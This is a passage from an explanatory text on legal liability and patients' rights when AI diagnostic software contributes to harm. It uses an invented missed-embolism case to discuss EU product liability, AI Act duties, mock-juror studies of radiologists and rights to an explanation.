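| Total | 400 | 24 | 6% |

The apparent poor calibration is mostly a problem with missing data. When the field is filled in, chance could explain the difference between the observed 2.7% and the predicted 2%. Reviewing only the 24 missed embolisms would have shown that 16 had a blank field, but not whether blanks were unusual. Even the full table doesn't prove the cause, since staff may leave more fields blank for very ill patients. Investigators could check this by filling in the true surgical histories and running the model again.

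Comparing hospitals helps locate the fault. If the pattern appears at only one hospital, the connection between its record system and the software is a likely cause. If it appears everywhere, the maker should look at the software itself. Usually only the maker can compare hospitals this way, so they should send the maker the stored inputs and screens along with a description of the harm.

Medical device rules already require makers to report serious incidents to regulators. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. "Indirectly" matters for diagnostic software because any harm it causes normally comes through a clinician's decision. If a hospital files the invented case only as a doctor's mistake,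 the regulator might not learn of a software fault.

### The clinician and the hospital

National law generally governs claims against doctors and hospitals. Courts usually ask whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given in the same circumstances. Those circumstances include the software's result, but following it isn't automatically a defence. In the invented case, a court would probably ask whether a competent doctor would have asked a breathless man about recent operations, whatever the software displayed. The MHRA's expert group was also concerned about the legal side of over-reliance, and Alattal and colleagues argue that practitioners should keep the authority to make the final decision. That authority also makes it harder for practitioners to blame the software.

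The doctor's first note could help or harm her in court. It shows that she recognised the danger, but also that she cancelled the scan that would have found the embolism. If clinicians expect lawyers to use such notes against them, they may write vague ones, and investigators will lose their best evidence of how the software influenced the decision.

A hospital may have to answer for its staff's negligence and for its own decisions, such as how it connects the software to patient records, which threshold it sets and how it trains doctors. Under the AI Act, hospitals that use such software are deployers and have their own duties. In *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?*, Taylor Wessing expects hospitals to lack the resources to meet all of these duties and recommends that makers help them.

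### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Two American experiments tested how a radiologist's use of AI affects whether lay people blame them for a missed diagnosis. In the first, more than 1,300 participants read about two radiologists being sued. One had missed a brain bleed, and the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had detected the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

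Participants judged radiologists more harshly for overriding an AI that correctly found the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI found could be legally worse than missing it without AI. Information about the AI's error rates can reduce the blame, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. A radiologist has a better reason to reject a flag if most of the AI's flags are false alarms.

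In the second experiment, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point difference runs from about 11 to 33 points.

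The second reading reduced the blame even though the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to record their own view first, whether or not doing so affects accuracy. Radiologists may also learn that accepting a flag is legally safer than rejecting it, which would lead to more unnecessary tests.

Participants in both studies read short invented cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence with each other. Neither experiment varied the explanation the radiologist saw, so neither can show whether a heatmap over the missed bleed would increase the blame. The doctor in the embolism case followed a wrong result instead of overriding a right one, so the finding about overriding doesn't apply to her.

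### The maker's liability in the EU

New EU rules will make it easier for injured patients to claim compensation from manufacturers. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and treats software as a product. It applies to products that first go on sale or into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, but was corrected in May 2026). The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, including most software hospitals use now, although a major update may bring older software under the new rules.

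A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed embolism doesn't prove a defect, because no one is entitled to expect software to find every case. The patient could argue more convincingly that software shouldn't treat a blank surgery field as "no".

He would normally have to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. Once he shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. According to the European Union's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this can include documents the maker must compile from existing evidence. A table of missed embolisms grouped by which field was blank would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a court could order the maker to run new tests on an old model.

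These disclosure rules apply to the parties in the case. If the patient sues only the maker, national law determines whether he can get the copy of the screen and the doctor's notes from the hospital.

The court must also presume some facts in the patient's favour, unless the maker disproves them.

| What the patient has to show | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds earlier complaints about blank fields |
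| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | It lacks the logging that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in normal or foreseeable use | Defect | It displays another patient's result |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | It ignores missing data, and a high-risk patient goes without a scan |
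| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can trace how the model reached 2%, but tests suggest a fault |

The last presumption is the most important for black-box models. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty, and under them the patient doesn't have to describe how the AI works inside. A patient can therefore win without an explanation of the model, though tests such as the rerun with the knee operation would help him show that a defect was likely. The maker could also use such a test in its defence, for example if the risk had stayed at 2% after the correction.

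A warning isn't enough to make a defective product safe. Under the directive's recitals, foreseeable use can include mistakes people make through lack of concentration. Over-reliance on AI, or automation bias, is well documented, so a patient could argue that it is foreseeable too, and that an instruction to "check every result" doesn't protect the maker. But the directive doesn't mention automation bias, so courts will have to decide.

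If a defect and the doctor's mistake both caused the harm, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the patient. The maker may be able to recover part of the compensation from the doctor or hospital under national law.

Makers can escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. EU countries can restrict this defence. The defence might cover a shortcut that no available test could find, but it becomes harder to use as researchers publish more ways of finding shortcuts. Makers can't argue that a fault appeared only after the sale if it comes from software or an update they control.

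A hospital can legally become the maker if it develops software for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. A public hospital isn't automatically exempt, because the recitals include products made for publicly funded services. A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients should therefore check whether the change counts as substantial.

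Patients have three years to sue, starting when they know or should know about the harm, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally ends 10 years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Hospitals and manufacturers that delete records after a few months could therefore lose evidence years before a patient sues.

### What a patient can demand

Patients may want an explanation even if they don't intend to sue. In the EU, data-protection law gives people a right to one for some automated decisions. In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

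A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result. It also explained that if the company claims the information is a trade secret, the company must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she can see.

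The words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible explanation isn't enough. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the woman received suggested she was creditworthy, although the real assessment had led to the refusal. A hospital that gave patients a post hoc explanation without testing whether it was faithful to the model could have a similar problem.

However, this right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The man with the embolism probably couldn't use it, because a doctor made the decision. A 2023 ruling by the same court widened the category. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. A patient could argue that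 the same applies to doctors who nearly always follow a risk score, but the ruling was about credit. The Dutch mammography strategy seems more likely to qualify, because the AI alone would decide some results.

The man would still have the right to see his personal data and check that they are correct. That might be more useful to him than an explanation of the model, because he would notice the entry "recent surgery: no".

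Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right to an explanation, which also covers decisions a person makes with the help of AI. The organisation using the AI must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and education. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, medical devices count as high-risk through a different list, Annex I. Article 86 therefore doesn't cover most diagnostic software.

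There may be exceptions, since IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that Annex III may include some medical devices. The most likely exception is software for triaging emergency patients, which the original annex lists among essential services.

Neither right therefore covers most patients, because a doctor makes the final decision and the software isn't in Annex III. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, says the two laws give patients legal grounds to ask for explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, but that claim is too broad for ordinary diagnostic support. Ankolekar also points out that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

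*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) discusses a proposal by the ethicists Ploug and Holm to give patients a right to contest AI diagnoses. Patients would receive information about the data, possible bias, the system's accuracy and its role in the decision. Gerdes objects that even patients who know data science may lack the medical knowledge to judge whether a dataset is sound, and that the information may overwhelm others. It may be more useful to the hospital staff who assess the software.

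### Accountability or misplaced blame

Gerdes argues that explanations help doctors take responsibility for their decisions. In an example by Bjerring and Busch, an accurate black-box system recommends removing both of a cancer patient's breasts. Without the system's reasons, the doctor can't discuss the recommendation properly, and the patient can't give informed consent. Gerdes considers thorough testing combined with an approximate explanation to be enough. Gerdes also cites a Danish survey in which people's first priority for medical AI was that physicians remain responsible for treatment, followed by explainability.

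The objection is that an explanation can make a doctor look responsible for a fault she had no way to detect. The system's maker or the hospital can argue that she saw the reasons and should have noticed the problem. But the experts who examined the wrong 97% heart-attack result found its reasons clinically valid. Gerdes acknowledges that doctors' accountability can also be an argument for relying on validation instead of explanations.

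The embolism case supports both views, depending on the fault. The screen showed "no recent surgery", which the doctor could have corrected by asking one question, so the explanation gave her a fair chance to catch that error. The screen didn't show that the waiting area had lowered the score, and she couldn't have known it. It would be fair to hold her responsible only for what a competent doctor could have checked on that screen in the time she had. If investigators rely on a recomputed explanation that lists the waiting area, they may blame her for missing a factor her screen didn't show.
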